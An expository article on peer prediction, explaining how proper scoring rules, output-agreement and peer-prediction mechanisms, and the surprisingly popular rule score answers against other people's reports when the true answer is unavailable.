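# Using a Peer's Predictions in Place of Missing True Labels

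## Scoring answers when the true answer is unavailable

Peer prediction is a family of methods for scoring answers that nobody can check. The scorer compares one person's answer with another person's answer to the same question, and pays or ranks people by the comparison. Economists and computer scientists have studied these methods since the early 2000s, mostly for product reviews, crowd labelling and forecasting.

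Suppose that in the spring of 2020 a government considers a national mask mandate, asks a panel of forecasters how many COVID-19 deaths it would prevent, and then drops the plan. By the end of the year the death toll is roughly known, but nobody can observe what it would have been with a mandate. Forecasting tournaments have tended to avoid such questions, partly because, as Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reciprocal Scoring*, no later event can settle who was right.

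A company that keeps advertisements off unsuitable web pages needs people to sort many sites by hand, into categories ranging from "general audience" to "porn". In *Crowdsourcing using Mechanical Turk*, Ipeirotis (2011) reported that a student intern sorted 200 sites an hour for $15, while workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, sorted 2,500 an hour for $12. A label therefore cost 7.5 cents from the intern and about half a cent from a crowd worker. If the intern rechecks every label, each check costs about sixteen times as much as the label itself, and the company saves nothing by using the crowd. According to *Cost-Effective Quality Assurance in Crowd Labeling*, checking a piece of crowd work often takes as much effort as doing it.

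The labelling job is easier than the mask mandate question, because the company can pay to find out the true labels, while no amount of money would reveal the truth about the mandate. Lehmann (2024) notes in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* that a payment rule that works when the truth is known still works when the truth is only sometimes available. For example, one can ask researchers which of ten studies will replicate and pay them according to their answers, as long as at least one of the ten might be rerun. So the company could check one site in fifty, at random, which would add 0.15 cents to the price of each label. It would learn little about a worker who labelled only thirty sites, but that worker would still have a reason to be careful. Lehmann advises scoring against the truth whenever it is available, without using peers.

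The true answer can be unavailable for other reasons. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, mention products whose "quality" has no objective measure, and facts that only the owners know, such as how often a machine breaks down. They also describe an admissions committee member who can effectively veto applicants by rating them badly, so that no outcome ever contradicts those ratings. Some outcomes arrive too late for rewards based on them to motivate anyone. Lehmann adds forecasts of bankruptcy and global catastrophe, where a forecaster who turns out to be right cannot expect to collect the reward. Ghosh, Ligett and colleagues (2018), in *Buying Private Data without Verification*, consider a survey of how common AIDS is among university professors, in which each respondent knows her own status but the surveyor cannot directly verify it.

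### Terms and notation

The *ground truth*, Y, is the correct answer to a question, whether or not anyone can observe it. Most of the theory deals with yes/no questions, so Y is 1 or 0. An *agent* is anyone who answers the question. Her *signal* is her private evidence about it, such as what she saw when she opened the site or what she knows about masks. Her *report*, q, is the answer she gives, which can be a plain answer (0 or 1) or a probability. If she reports q = 0.7, she is saying that Y has a 70% chance of being 1. Most of the difficulties arise because she can report something she doesn't believe.

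A *peer* is another agent who answers the same question. When the scorer uses the peer's report in place of the ground truth, that report becomes the *reference report*, Z. For a yes/no question Z can be wrong in two ways, and each needs its own number:

- e+ = Pr[Z = 0 given Y = 1], the chance that the reference report is 0 when the truth is 1;
- e- = Pr[Z = 1 given Y = 0], the chance that it is 1 when the truth is 0.

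The notation follows *Surrogate Scoring Rules* by Liu, Wang and Chen. The plus and minus signs refer to the truth, not the report, so e+ is the false negative rate and e- is the false positive rate.

A single error rate can make a careless worker look better than a conscientious one, which is why each worker gets two, one for pornographic sites (Y = 1) and one for general-audience sites. By comparing one Mechanical Turk worker's labels with those of nine others, Ipeirotis estimated that the worker labelled 99.2% of the porn sites "general audience" and only 0.05% of the general-audience sites "porn". The worker labelled almost everything "general audience", presumably without looking. If 85% of sites are fit for a general audience, someone who gives every site that label is wrong only 15% of the time, while a conscientious worker who errs on 20% of sites of each kind is wrong 20% of the time.

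The pure version of the lazy strategy has error rates e+ = 1 and e- = 0, while the conscientious worker has 0.2 for both. The reference report Z is 1 with probability 1 - e+ when the truth is 1, and with probability e- when the truth is 0. These two probabilities are equal exactly when e+ + e- = 1, and then the report has the same distribution whatever the site contains. So a reference report is *informative* if and only if e+ + e- is not 1, as Liu and colleagues state in a lemma. The sum is 1 for the lazy strategy and 0.4 for the conscientious worker, so only the conscientious worker's reports are informative. Reports with a sum above 1 are informative too. For example, if someone is known to get every site wrong, reversing their answers gives the true labels.

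### Proper scoring rules

It helps to see first how scoring works when Y is available. The standard tool is a *proper scoring rule*, a formula that gives a forecaster the best expected score for stating the probability she believes. The best-known is the Brier score, which in the form that Liu and colleagues use is

1 - (q - Y)².

A forecaster who says 1 gets 1 point if she is right and 0 if she is wrong. Suppose she believes the chance that Y = 1 is 0.7 and wonders whether to sound more confident by saying 0.9.

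| Report q | Score if Y = 1 | Score if Y = 0 | Expected score, given a belief of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.51 = 0.79 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.19 = 0.75 |

Exaggerating raises her score by 0.08 points if the event happens and lowers it by 0.32 if it does not, so at a belief of 0.7 it lowers her expected score by 0.04. For any belief p and report q, her expected score is 1 - p(1 - p) - (q - p)². Her report does not affect the p(1 - p) term, and (q - p)² is a penalty for misreporting that is zero only when q = p. The rule is *strictly* proper because only the honest report maximizes her expected score.

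Some sensible-looking formulas lack this property. For example, 1 - |q - Y| subtracts the distance itself instead of its square. A forecaster with a belief of 0.7 expects a score of 0.58 if she reports honestly and 0.70 if she reports 1, so she does best by claiming to be certain when she isn't.

Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Brier with the first rule of this kind, in 1950, and John McCarthy with the first clear statement of the general concept, in 1956. They write the Brier score as a penalty, (q - Y)², so lower is better, but elsewhere in the literature higher scores are better. The guarantee requires that agents care only about their expected score. Someone who dislikes risk may move her report towards 0.5 to avoid a very bad result, and a separate line of work tries to correct this.

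The formula cannot be computed without Y. The scorer could pay everyone the same amount instead. Then nobody has a reason to lie, but as Lehmann observes, an agent who cares only about the reward will not put effort into a question if the effort earns her nothing.

The scorer could also use the peer's report, Z, in place of the true answer. The Brier score is then strictly proper for Z rather than for the true answer, so the agent does best by reporting the probability that Z is 1. Suppose again that she believes 0.7, that the peer has error rates e+ = 0.2 and e- = 0.1, and that the peer's mistakes don't depend on what she saw. The chance that the peer reports 1 is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59, so her best report is 0.59. If she honestly reports 0.7, she loses about 0.012 points in expectation.

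### Two jobs for one score

People want a score to work as both an incentive and a measurement. It should give agents a reason to be truthful and also to be careful, since forming an opinion takes time. Anyone who reads the scores afterwards should be able to tell how accurate each agent was.

When the truth is available, the same formula can both reward honest reporting and measure accuracy. If the true probability of the event replaces the agent's belief p in the calculation above, the squared distance that penalized misreporting now measures how far off the report was. Its average over many questions can be used to rank forecasters. In *Recent Trends in Information Elicitation*, Frongillo and Waggoner similarly note that the loss functions used in machine learning are the same objects as the proper scoring rules that economists use as incentives. But Waghmare and Ziegel warn that two proper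 scoring rules can rank the same imperfect forecasters differently, no matter how much data there is.

Scoring workers against a peer instead of the truth can encourage honest answers without accurately measuring skill. Suppose Ana and Ben each label 90% of sites correctly and earn a point whenever they match a peer. There are two equally common kinds of site, and all workers make their mistakes independently. Ana's peer is right 95% of the time, so Ana matches on 86% of sites (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05). Ben's peer is right 60% of the time, so Ben matches on 58%. Both match more often with their honest label than with the opposite one, so the scheme rewards honesty, though weakly in Ben's case. But it is useless for measuring skill, because it puts two equally skilled workers 28 percentage points apart.

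A record of agreement can also be a fair measurement until people are rewarded for agreeing. Suppose an online marketplace records, without telling buyers, how often each buyer's rating of a seller agrees with other buyers' ratings. Careless buyers agree less often, so the record may well be a decent guide to who takes ratings seriously. Then the marketplace starts to pay for agreement. Miller and colleagues describe a buyer who has a bad experience with a seller whose history is excellent. She still expects the next buyer to be satisfied, so she does not report what happened to her.

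Evidence that peer-based scores measure accuracy does not show that they encourage honesty, or vice versa. A study may find that the scores track accuracy in old forecasts, but those forecasters were not trying to please a peer and might have answered differently if they had been. Similarly, a proof that agents score best by being honest does not establish that the highest-scoring agent is the most accurate. According to Liu and colleagues, most of the literature has focused on incentives, with mechanisms that reward correlation between two agents' reports rather than closeness to the truth.

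### Why other agents' behaviour matters

A forecaster who is scored against Y does best by being honest, whatever the other forecasters do. When she is scored against Z, her best strategy can depend on what the others do, because another agent chooses Z. This makes scoring a game, and the usual way to analyse a game is to look for its equilibria. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each agent, such that no agent can expect to do better by changing only her own. A game can have several equilibria, and the agents may not settle on the one the designer wanted.

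In the labelling job, if the other workers label honestly and their labels are good enough, a worker paid for matching them does best to label honestly too. This is called a *truthful equilibrium*. But if all the others mark every site "general audience", she does best to do the same, and the company pays full price for useless labels. This is an *uninformative equilibrium*, in which reports ignore the signals and nobody gains by deviating. Saying that honesty is an equilibrium is therefore a weak claim. Miller and colleagues remark that if there are no payments at all, every pattern of reporting is an equilibrium, including honesty, because nobody has anything to gain or lose. A designer wants at least a *strict* truthful equilibrium, where an agent who departs from honesty loses something.

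### Where the idea comes from

The best-known precursor to scoring answers against other people's answers is a warning about the method. In *The general theory of employment, interest and money* (1936), Keynes likened professional investment to a newspaper competition in which readers pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs. The prize goes to the reader whose choice comes closest to the average preference of all the competitors, so a sensible competitor tries to guess "what average opinion expects average opinion to be" (reprinted in *Quotable Keynes*) instead of picking the faces she finds prettiest.

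Economic theorists later reached a more hopeful conclusion. They showed in theory that if agents' private information is correlated, a designer can generally use payments to extract it. Miller and colleagues trace this result to papers by d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet and by Crémer and McLean, from 1979 to 1988. Separately from this theoretical work, Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish described a practical system in 2004, the ESP Game, in which two strangers look at the same image and score when they type the same word. The game later became the Google image labeler, and according to Faltings, in *Game-theoretic Mechanisms for Eliciting Accurate Information*, it supplied the labelled images for the first practical computer vision systems.

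In 2004, Drazen Prelec published the "Bayesian Truth Serum", a scheme for questions whose true answer cannbe known. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser had already circulated an early form of their proposal as a working paper in 2002, and the journal version, *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005), introduced the name "peer prediction". In *Information Elicitation Sans Verification*, Waggoner and Chen found it paradoxical that the ESP Game, an image-labeling game, had done so well in practice while seeming to need none of the assumptions that the theoretical schemes depended on.

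Many more proposals have followed. Lehmann reviews more than 25 and does not yet recommend using any of them in science, policy or business, because there are few experiments, their results are mostly weak, and the people the payments are meant to keep honest usually cannot understand how the payments work.

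## What agents are paid for when a peer's answer replaces the truth

When the peer's report Z replaces Y, a forecaster's best report under the Brier score is her probability that the peer will report 1, instead of her belief about the event. The gap between the two depends on the peer's error rates.

### The peer's answer in the Brier score

Write r for the chance, as the forecaster sees it, that the peer says 1. Her expected score follows the same formula as when Y is known, with r in place of her belief about the event:

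1 - r(1 - r) - (q - r)².

Her best report is therefore r, and her belief about the event itself, p, matters only because it affects r. If the event is true, the peer says 1 with probability 1 - e+, and if it is false he says 1 with probability e-. She doesn't know which case she is in, but she can average over the two. Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, point out that the expected Brier score is linear in the probability of the event, so a forecaster who is unsure of that probability should report its average. Here that gives

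r = p(1 - e+) + (1 - p)e-,

provided that, once the truth is fixed, the peer's mistakes have nothing to do with what she saw. Take again the peer with e+ = 0.2 and e- = 0.1. A forecaster who believes 0.9 does best by reporting 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73. If she reports 0.9 anyway, she loses 0.17², or about 0.029 points.

| Her belief that Y = 1 | Her best report |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.20 | 0.24 |
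| 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.55 | 0.485 |
| 0.90 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.80 |

Even a forecaster who is certain never reports less than 0.10 or more than 0.80. Because this peer wrongly says 0 more often than he wrongly says 1, her reports move towards one third, rather than towards 0.5 as they would if she were merely being cautious. When she believes the event has a probability of 0.55, she reports a probability below 0.5.

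As long as e+ + e- is below 1, the agent's report still rises with her belief. A designer can therefore learn from her reports which of several events she considers most likely, provided the peer's error rates are the same for all of them. But the 0.73 she reports is not the probability she actually assigns to the event.

The substitution also makes the score unreliable as a measure of accuracy, even when nobody is trying to exploit it. Suppose two forecasters assess events that each have a 90% chance of happening, and both report what they believe. One says 0.9 and the other says 0.75. Scored against the truth, the better forecaster averages 0.910 and the worse one 0.888. Scored against this peer, they average 0.774 and 0.803, so the worse forecaster scores higher. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes a corrected formula whose expected value equals the Brier score against the truth. The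 designer can use it if he knows both of the peer's error rates.

### Paying for agreement

Many tasks call for a label or a sentence rather than a probability. The obvious scheme for these tasks is to reward people for giving the same answer, as the ESP Game does. The game's inventors later coined the term *output agreement* for such schemes, and *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge* (Waggoner and Chen, 2014) gives a general definition. Two players receive the same question, the designer chooses a measure of the distance between answers, and each player's reward increases as the distance decreases. If the task is to transcribe thirty seconds of speech, for example, the distance could be the number of edits needed to turn one transcript into the other.

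A player who recognizes a woodcock in a picture may type "bird" because she doubts that her partner knows what a woodcock is. The designer would like to have her more specific knowledge, but it earns her nothing unless her partner also knows the word and expects her to use it. His expectation depends on what he thinks she believes he knows. Economists call a fact *common knowledge* if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

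Waggoner and Chen prove that output agreement always has a strict equilibrium in which both players give the correct answer according to their common knowledge. Both players know everything that is common knowledge, so each can work out this answer. The distance between their answers is then zero, and both earn the maximum. A player who gives any other answer creates some distance and earns less. Suppose both players can tell dogs from other animals but only one can recognize a dachshund. In this equilibrium both say "dog", even when one of them recognizes a dachshund.

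Players who start out honest may not even end up reporting their common knowledge. In another of Waggoner and Chen's examples, a hidden value is A in state 1 (probability 0.40) and B in states 2 (0.35) and 3 (0.25). Carla can tell state 1 from the other two, so she always knows the value. Dan can only tell whether the state is 3. Each must name the more likely value, and they earn a point if they agree.

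If Dan answers honestly, he says B in state 3 and A otherwise, since A then has a 53% chance of being right. When Carla sees that the value is B, there is a 58% chance that the world is in state 2, where Dan will say A, so she does best to say A to match him. She therefore says A in every state, and once Dan works this out, he does best to do the same. In state 3 both of them know that the value is B, yet both report A. The only information they share is the original odds, which favour B by 60 to 40. They would have been right more often if they had ignored what they saw and answered according to those odds.

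The outcome is less erratic if the designer counts A as 0 and B as 1, asks both players for the expected value, and penalizes them by the squared distance between their reports. Each player's best reply is then the report she expects from the other. Carla can start with what she knows, work out Dan's best reply, then her own best reply to that, and so on.

| Carla's reasoning | Her report if the value is A | Her report if the value is B |
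|---|---|---|
| She reports what she knows | 0 | 1 |
| She replies to Dan's best reply | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| She repeats the exercise | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| She carries on indefinitely | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Waggoner and Chen prove that for averages this process always ends at the common-knowledge answer, which here is 0.60. Carla knows the value for certain in every state, but she ends up reporting 0.60 whatever she sees.

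A more sophisticated payment rule would have this problem too, unless the designer made some assumptions about what the players know. Waggoner and Chen's proof uses an expert among laypeople. Suppose one player can tell a woodcock from a snipe and nobody else can. The others see a brown bird with a long beak in both cases, so their reports have the same distribution whichever bird it is. Since the expert's pay can depend only on her own report and theirs, each of her possible answers has the same expected pay for a woodcock as for a snipe. No payment rule can therefore make "woodcock" her uniquely best answer for one bird and "snipe" for the other.

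Waggoner and Chen would not abandon output agreement because of this. In paid crowd work, the designer often cannot tell a worker's private insight from noise, and may want consensus anyway. The designer can also choose who takes part. Ornithologists, for example, probably share common knowledge of the difference between a woodcock and a snipe, so paying them for agreement can get them to report it.

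### Paying for a forecast of the peer's answer

Paying for agreement can fail even when there are only two possible answers and everybody understands both, as it did with the buyer who kept quiet about a bad experience with a reputable seller. Miller and colleagues give an example in which half of the products are good and half are bad. Customers have a good experience with 85% of good products and 45% of bad ones. If a customer has a bad experience, the product is probably bad, but the next customer still has a 54% chance of a good experience. The first customer would therefore match the next one more often by reporting a good experience.

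Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser propose rewarding a customer for how well her report predicts another customer's report. Their method has four steps.

1. The designer works out how common each type of product is and how often each type produces a good or a bad experience. From this he can calculate the joint distribution of any two customers' signals.
2. The customer reports her signal, "good" or "bad".
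3. The designer uses Bayes' rule to turn her report into a forecast, the probability that a second customer will report "good".
4. When the second customer reports, the designer applies a proper scoring rule to the forecast and pays the first customer her score.

She never has to state or calculate a probability. In effect, she bets on the second customer's report, and the designer sets the stake to suit the signal she says she had.

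Suppose half of all products are good and each customer's impression is right 80% of the time. A customer with a good impression believes that the product is good with probability 0.8, so the chance that a second customer also has a good impression is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If the first customer's impression is bad, that chance is 0.32. When the first customer has a good impression and truthfully reports "good", the designer enters a forecast of 0.68 for her, and her expected Brier score is 1 - 0.68 × 0.32 = 0.782. If she lies, he enters 0.32 and her expected score falls by (0.68 - 0.32)² to 0.653.

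In this example, the customer earns 0.898 if the two reports match and 0.538 if they don't, whichever answer she gives. The method is therefore equivalent to paying for agreement, because good and bad impressions are equally common. The payments are quite different for the products that 85% or 45% of customers like, where a good report leads to a forecast of 0.71 and a bad one to 0.54.

| Her report | Her score if the second customer reports "good" | Her score if the second customer reports "bad" |
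|---|---|---|
| "good" | 0.917 | 0.494 |
| "bad" | 0.784 | 0.713 |

A customer who reports "bad" earns slightly more if the second customer disagrees with her. Reporting "bad" gives up the chance of a high score for a fairly safe one either way, which suits someone unsure what the second customer will say. If her experience was bad, she expects to score 0.751 by reporting honestly and 0.720 by lying. Miller and colleagues use a logarithmic scoring rule for the same example, and honesty again has the higher expected score, at -0.69 against -0.75.

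The general proof follows the same lines. Assume that the second customer reports honestly. If the first customer reports her true signal, the designer derives from it the same forecast of the second report that she holds. A strictly proper rule gives that forecast the highest expected score, so a false report that leads to a different forecast lowers her expected score. The proof therefore requires different signals to lead to different forecasts, a condition that Miller and colleagues call *stochastic relevance*. This condition fails for the woodcock and the snipe, but Miller and colleagues show that when products differ in the signals they produce, it fails only by coincidence.

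The designer can multiply all the payments by the same number without changing which report is best, so he can make them large enough to reward effort. In the 80% example, a customer who doesn't bother to form an impression matches the second customer half the time, and one who does matches 68% of the time. If forming an impression costs her 10 cents' worth of effort, the bonus for matching has to exceed 10/0.18, or about 56 cents, to make the effort worthwhile. The designer then spends about 38 cents per rating to obtain 10 cents' worth of effort. He can recover the money by charging each customer what another customer earns, as long as there are at least three customers and no customer's report affects her own charge. But then honest customers gain nothing on average, and some may prefer not to take part.

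### What the designer must know

The first step assumes that the designer knows the joint distribution of the signals, and the rest depends on it. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating this distribution from past ratings. A website could sort its products into nine types by the share of customers who gave them a high rating (about 10%, 20%, and so on up to 90%), then count the products in each type. In their example, the predicted probability that the next customer will give a high rating rises from 0.50 to 0.59 after one high rating.

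A wrong estimate can remove the incentive to be honest. Suppose buyers are rating sellers and, as in the earlier example, their impressions are right 80% of the time. The designer thinks half the sellers are good, but 90% are, and the buyers know it. A buyer who has a bad experience still thinks there is a 62% chance that the next buyer will report a good one. The designer's payments amount to a bonus for matching the next buyer's report, so she falsely reports a good experience. If he had used the right figure, his forecast would have been 0.78 after a good report and 0.62 after a bad one, and honesty would have raised her expected score by 0.028 points.

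Even a correct average may not be enough. Waggoner and Chen note that two people who both give a restaurant four stars may expect very different ratings from other diners, because one is hard to please or especially fond of Chinese food. The designer would need to account for each person's expectations. Miller and colleagues propose modelling different types of rater and letting raters report any other beliefs they hold, preferably before they try the product.

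They also describe an economist on a review panel who knows some computer science. She forms her own view of a proposal and has a fair idea of how the computer scientists will judge it. If the panel asks only for her own view, the designer's forecast leaves out what she knows about the computer scientists' likely views, and she may misreport her own to bring the forecast closer to what she expects. Their remedy is to ask her separately how the proposal looks from each discipline. This works if the questions cover everything she knows that would help predict the other reports.

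### What the proof leaves open

Miller and colleagues proved that honesty is a strict equilibrium, but agents may still be dishonest because the same payments allow other equilibria, including ones in which everyone gives the same answer. According to Kong and colleagues, the honest equilibrium typically doesn't pay the most.

The proof also doesn't imply that the most accurate agents earn the highest scores. *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction* (2021) distinguishes properties that hold in expectation, before anyone has reported, from the correlation between the scores agents actually receive and the quality of their reports. This correlation can be poor for a single rating. Suppose half of new sellers are good, and one buyer reports honestly and is right 80% of the time, while another pays no attention and always reports "good". If the designer compares them with different peers, the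 inattentive buyer scores higher 16% of the time and ties half the time.

This kind of noise averages out over many ratings. A designer who wants to use the scores to decide whom to invite back can also reduce it by choosing a suitable scoring rule. Miller and colleagues calculate that, for normally distributed signals and the same incentive to make an effort, the variance of payments is about a fifth lower under the logarithmic rule than under the quadratic rule (a form of the Brier score). But the logarithmic rule sets no limit on how much an agent can lose.

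More ratings don't help if agents answer questions of different difficulty. Suppose the designer uses the right figures for new sellers and for established ones, 90% of whom are good, and assumes that every buyer is right 80% of the time. An honest buyer who is right 80% of the time and rates established sellers earns 0.813 on average. A buyer who is right 90% of the time but rates new sellers earns only 0.804, because her peers make so many mistakes that she matches them just 74% of the time. Someone who calls every established seller good without paying attention earns 0.806.

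## When a peer's answer tracks the truth

A designer who sees only reports cannot check that they depend on the truth and so has to make assumptions. Most methods rely on four: the reference report is informative, the designer knows which label means what, agents err independently, and their error rates are the same on every question. Any one of these can fail while the other three hold.

### An informative reference

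The worker who labels every site "general audience" is an uninformative reference, because the label doesn't depend on what the site contains. A much more careful reference can also be uninformative.

Koren (2026), in *Theorist Toolbox*, describes a scheme that a team of language-model agents devised to make university graders honest. In the underlying model, a student's performance in a course is her ability minus the course's difficulty, plus chance, such as an unusually good exam. The scheme scored each grader against a forecast of that performance, calculated from the marks for every other combination of student and course.

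Suppose those other marks point to 70, and the grader reads an exam worth 85. The forecast would still be 70 if the exam were worth 55, so reading it doesn't help her match the forecast. She does best to report 70. An agent acting as reviewer tested the scheme on a small example and rejected it. Higher scores were better, and a grader who always reported the expected mark scored -1.130. One who combined the expected mark with what she saw, which the scheme counted as honest reporting, scored -1.348.

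Koren warns that none of the mathematics in the draft is verified, but the reason for the rejection doesn't depend on the exact scores. The forecast shows which students usually do well, but it contains no information about how they did on this exam, which is the only information the grader can add. A second person's mark for the same exam would not have this fault, because it would depend on how well the student did.

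### Which label means what

A report of 1 from an informative reference makes it more likely that the truth is 1 if e+ + e- is below 1, and less likely if the sum is above 1, so the designer needs to know which is the case. Liu and Chen (2017), in *Machine-Learning Aided Peer Prediction*, prove that seeing a label should raise a worker's belief in that label if and only if the sum is below 1.

Reports from honest, competent agents can look exactly like reports from equally competent agents who swap the two labels, so the designer can't settle this by assuming that his agents are competent. We can see this by comparing two worlds in which a company pays people to label websites.

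| | World with honest workers | World with workers who swap labels |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sites that are porn | 30% | 70% |
| Workers misjudge a porn site | 20% of the time | 10% of the time |
| Workers misjudge a general-audience site | 10% of the time | 20% of the time |
| Workers' judgement is right overall | 87% of the time | 87% of the time |
| One worker reports "porn" | 31% of sites | 31% of sites |
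| Two workers both report "porn" | 19.9% of sites | 19.9% of sites |
| Three workers all report "porn" | 15.4% of sites | 15.4% of sites |

Suppose the prior probability that Y = 1 is p, and honest agents report with error rates e+ and e-. Reversing every true answer while leaving the reports unchanged gives a second world, where the prior is 1 - p. When the truth was 0, agents correctly reported 0 with probability 1 - e-. The truth in those cases is now 1, so these reports are errors and the new false negative rate is 1 - e-. By the same reasoning, the new false positive rate is 1 - e+. Agents in the second world would produce the same reports if they saw the truth as well as before but swapped the labels. Liu and colleagues point out that every set of reports fits two such worlds, so the designer cannot learn which one he is in by collecting more reports.

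One fact from outside the reports is enough to tell the two worlds apart. If the company knows that most sites are fit for a general audience, its workers must be honest. Liu and colleagues assume only that the designer knows which answer is more common, not by how much. This doesn't help if the two answers are equally common, but rechecking a few sites would, because 87% of the labels are right in one world and 13% in the other. With three possible answers, there are six ways to match labels to meanings, and the designer needs to know how all three answers rank by frequency.

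Workers are unlikely to swap labels by accident unless the form is confusing. Whether they would gain by swapping on purpose depends on the payments. According to Liu and Chen, swapping was an equilibrium in all the earlier mechanisms and paid the same as honesty. Their own mechanism, in which the designer knows how common each answer is, rules out this equilibrium.

### Independent errors

Two agents' reports are *conditionally independent* if, once the truth is fixed, either report says nothing more about the other. In symbols, for every pair of answers a and b,

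Pr[Z₁ = a and Z₂ = b given Y] = Pr[Z₁ = a given Y] × Pr[Z₂ = b given Y].

The reports will still agree more often than chance, because both follow the truth.

Suppose half of the sites are porn, and two workers each mislabel 20% of the porn sites and 20% of the others. If their errors are independent, they both report "porn" for 64% of porn sites and 4% of the others. The odds that a label they agree on is right are therefore 16 to 1, or 94%, compared with 80% for a label from one worker.

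Now suppose that both workers judge each site by its name without opening it, and that the names are misleading for 20% of sites of each kind. Each worker's error rates are the same as before, and each still labels sites correctly more often than not. The two now agree on every site instead of 68% of them, but the second worker's labels add no information to the first's, and the labels they agree on are right only 80% of the time.

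Agreement between reports shows that they have a common cause. It is evidence about the truth only if the truth is the only possible common cause, which conditional independence guarantees. Liu and colleagues note that if agents can coordinate on other shared information, no mechanism without access to the truth can make them report their true beliefs. Their method can also work where no objective answer exists, such as whether an essay is well written, if the essay's quality is the only thing that links the readers' opinions.

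Many other mechanisms allow a wider range of correlations because they are designed to make people report what they saw, whether or not it was true. The two workers who look only at names could satisfy such a mechanism by honestly reporting what each name suggests.

### Equal error rates

The remaining assumption is that e+ and e- are the same on every question. It matters whenever the designer learns about agents from their reports on many questions and applies what he learned to each question.

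Suppose two agents err independently on each question, each is wrong on 5% of easy questions and 45% of hard ones, and half of the questions are hard. Each agent is then wrong on 25% of all questions. Both are wrong on 0.25% of the easy questions and 20.25% of the hard ones, which is 10.25% overall. If each agent had a 25% chance of error on every question, both would be wrong on only 6.25%. The difference arises because when one agent is wrong, the question is probably hard, so the other is wrong 41% of the time instead of 25%.

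The mixture makes the agents look more accurate than they are. They agree on 70.5% of the pool. A designer who assumes a single error rate for all questions and both answers would infer that each agent is wrong 18% of the time, and would expect the answers they agree on to be wrong less than 5% of the time. Those answers are actually wrong 14.5% of the time.

Liu and colleagues think the assumption is natural for similar questions, such as whether each study a journal published in one year will replicate. They are more doubtful about multiple-choice questions. The third option in a question about an election has nothing to do with the third option in a question about oil prices, so there is little reason to expect forecasters to confuse the third option with the others at the same rate in both questions.

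Liu and Chen allow questions to differ in one way. Their mechanism trains a classifier on the other workers' labels and on features of each site, then uses the classifier's output as the reference report. The classifier can give some sites a higher probability of porn than others, and most sites need only one worker. But the workers' error rates still have to be the same on every porn site, and the same on every general-audience site.

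### When most people are wrong

A majority vote can give the wrong answer to a single question, though it is the natural method when there are no similar questions to learn from. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) found that most people say Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, presumably because they know it is a large, historic city in the state. The minority who disagree probably know that the capital is Harrisburg.

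A larger crowd makes the majority more likely to be wrong when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. If each of 101 independent voters has a 60% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong about 98% of the time. This is the reverse of Condorcet's jury theorem, the classic argument for majority voting, under which a large crowd will almost certainly be right if each voter is slightly more likely to be right than wrong.

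Giving more weight to confident voters does not help either. Prelec and colleagues found that people on both sides of the Philadelphia question were about equally confident. They also constructed an example, with invented figures, to show that no method based on votes and confidence can always work, even if every respondent reasons perfectly. The example compares Philadelphia with Columbia, which really is the capital of South Carolina, and assumes that all respondents know how many people would vote yes if the city were the capital and how many if it were not.

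| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Yes votes if the city is the capital | 95% | 67% |
| Yes votes if it is not | 67% | 17% |
| Actual yes votes | 67% | 67% |
| Yes voters' confidence that they are right | 67% | 67% |
| No voters' confidence that they are right | 83% | 83% |
| Yes votes that yes voters predict | 86% | 50% |
| Yes votes that no voters predict | 71% | 25% |
| Average prediction | 81% | 42% |

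The votes and the confidence are identical for the two cities, but the right answers are different. The votes about Philadelphia are still informative, because e+ is 0.05 and e- is 0.67, which add up to well below 1. A yes share of 67% is strong evidence that Philadelphia is not the capital, since the share would have been 95% if it were. But a designer who sees only the 67% doesn't have the 95% figure to compare it with.

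The respondents can supply the comparison. Prelec and colleagues propose the following rule.

1. Ask each person for her answer.
2. Ask her what percentage of people will give each answer.
3. Average the predictions.
4. Choose the answer that is more common than the average prediction.

They call the result the *surprisingly popular* answer. For Philadelphia, 67% said yes, but the average prediction was 81%, so "no" is surprisingly popular. For Columbia, 67% also said yes, but the average prediction was 42%, so "yes" is surprisingly popular. Both answers are correct.

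*Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) sets out the rule for two possible answers. The share of yes votes is 1 - e+ if the true answer is yes and e- if it is no, so when e+ + e- is below 1, the share is higher if the answer is yes. A respondent who isn't sure of the answer predicts a share between these two, weighted by her beliefs. The actual share is therefore above the average prediction if the answer is yes and below it if the answer is no.

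The designer doesn't need any of the numbers in the table, but the respondents must start from the same prior and have a fair idea of how people would vote in either case. There must also be enough respondents for the actual share to be close to its expected value. Even then, the rule would select the wrong answer if everyone swapped yes and no in both their votes and their predictions.

### How the rule has performed

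Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items. Three groups answered questions about the 50 US state capitals, and others answered 80 general knowledge questions. Dermatologists judged whether 80 skin lesions were malignant, and art professionals and laypeople estimated the prices of 90 artworks. Overall, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. On the items where people also reported their confidence, it made 24.2% fewer errors than a confidence-weighted vote and 22.2% fewer than choosing the answer whose supporters were most confident, though the last difference could be due to chance.

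Liu and colleagues, who later reused the data, report that the majority was right on 58% to 76% of the questions, depending on the group. The average over all the questions is about 67%, so the rule would have been right about 74% of the time. This is a useful gain, but the rule would still have been wrong on about a quarter of the questions.

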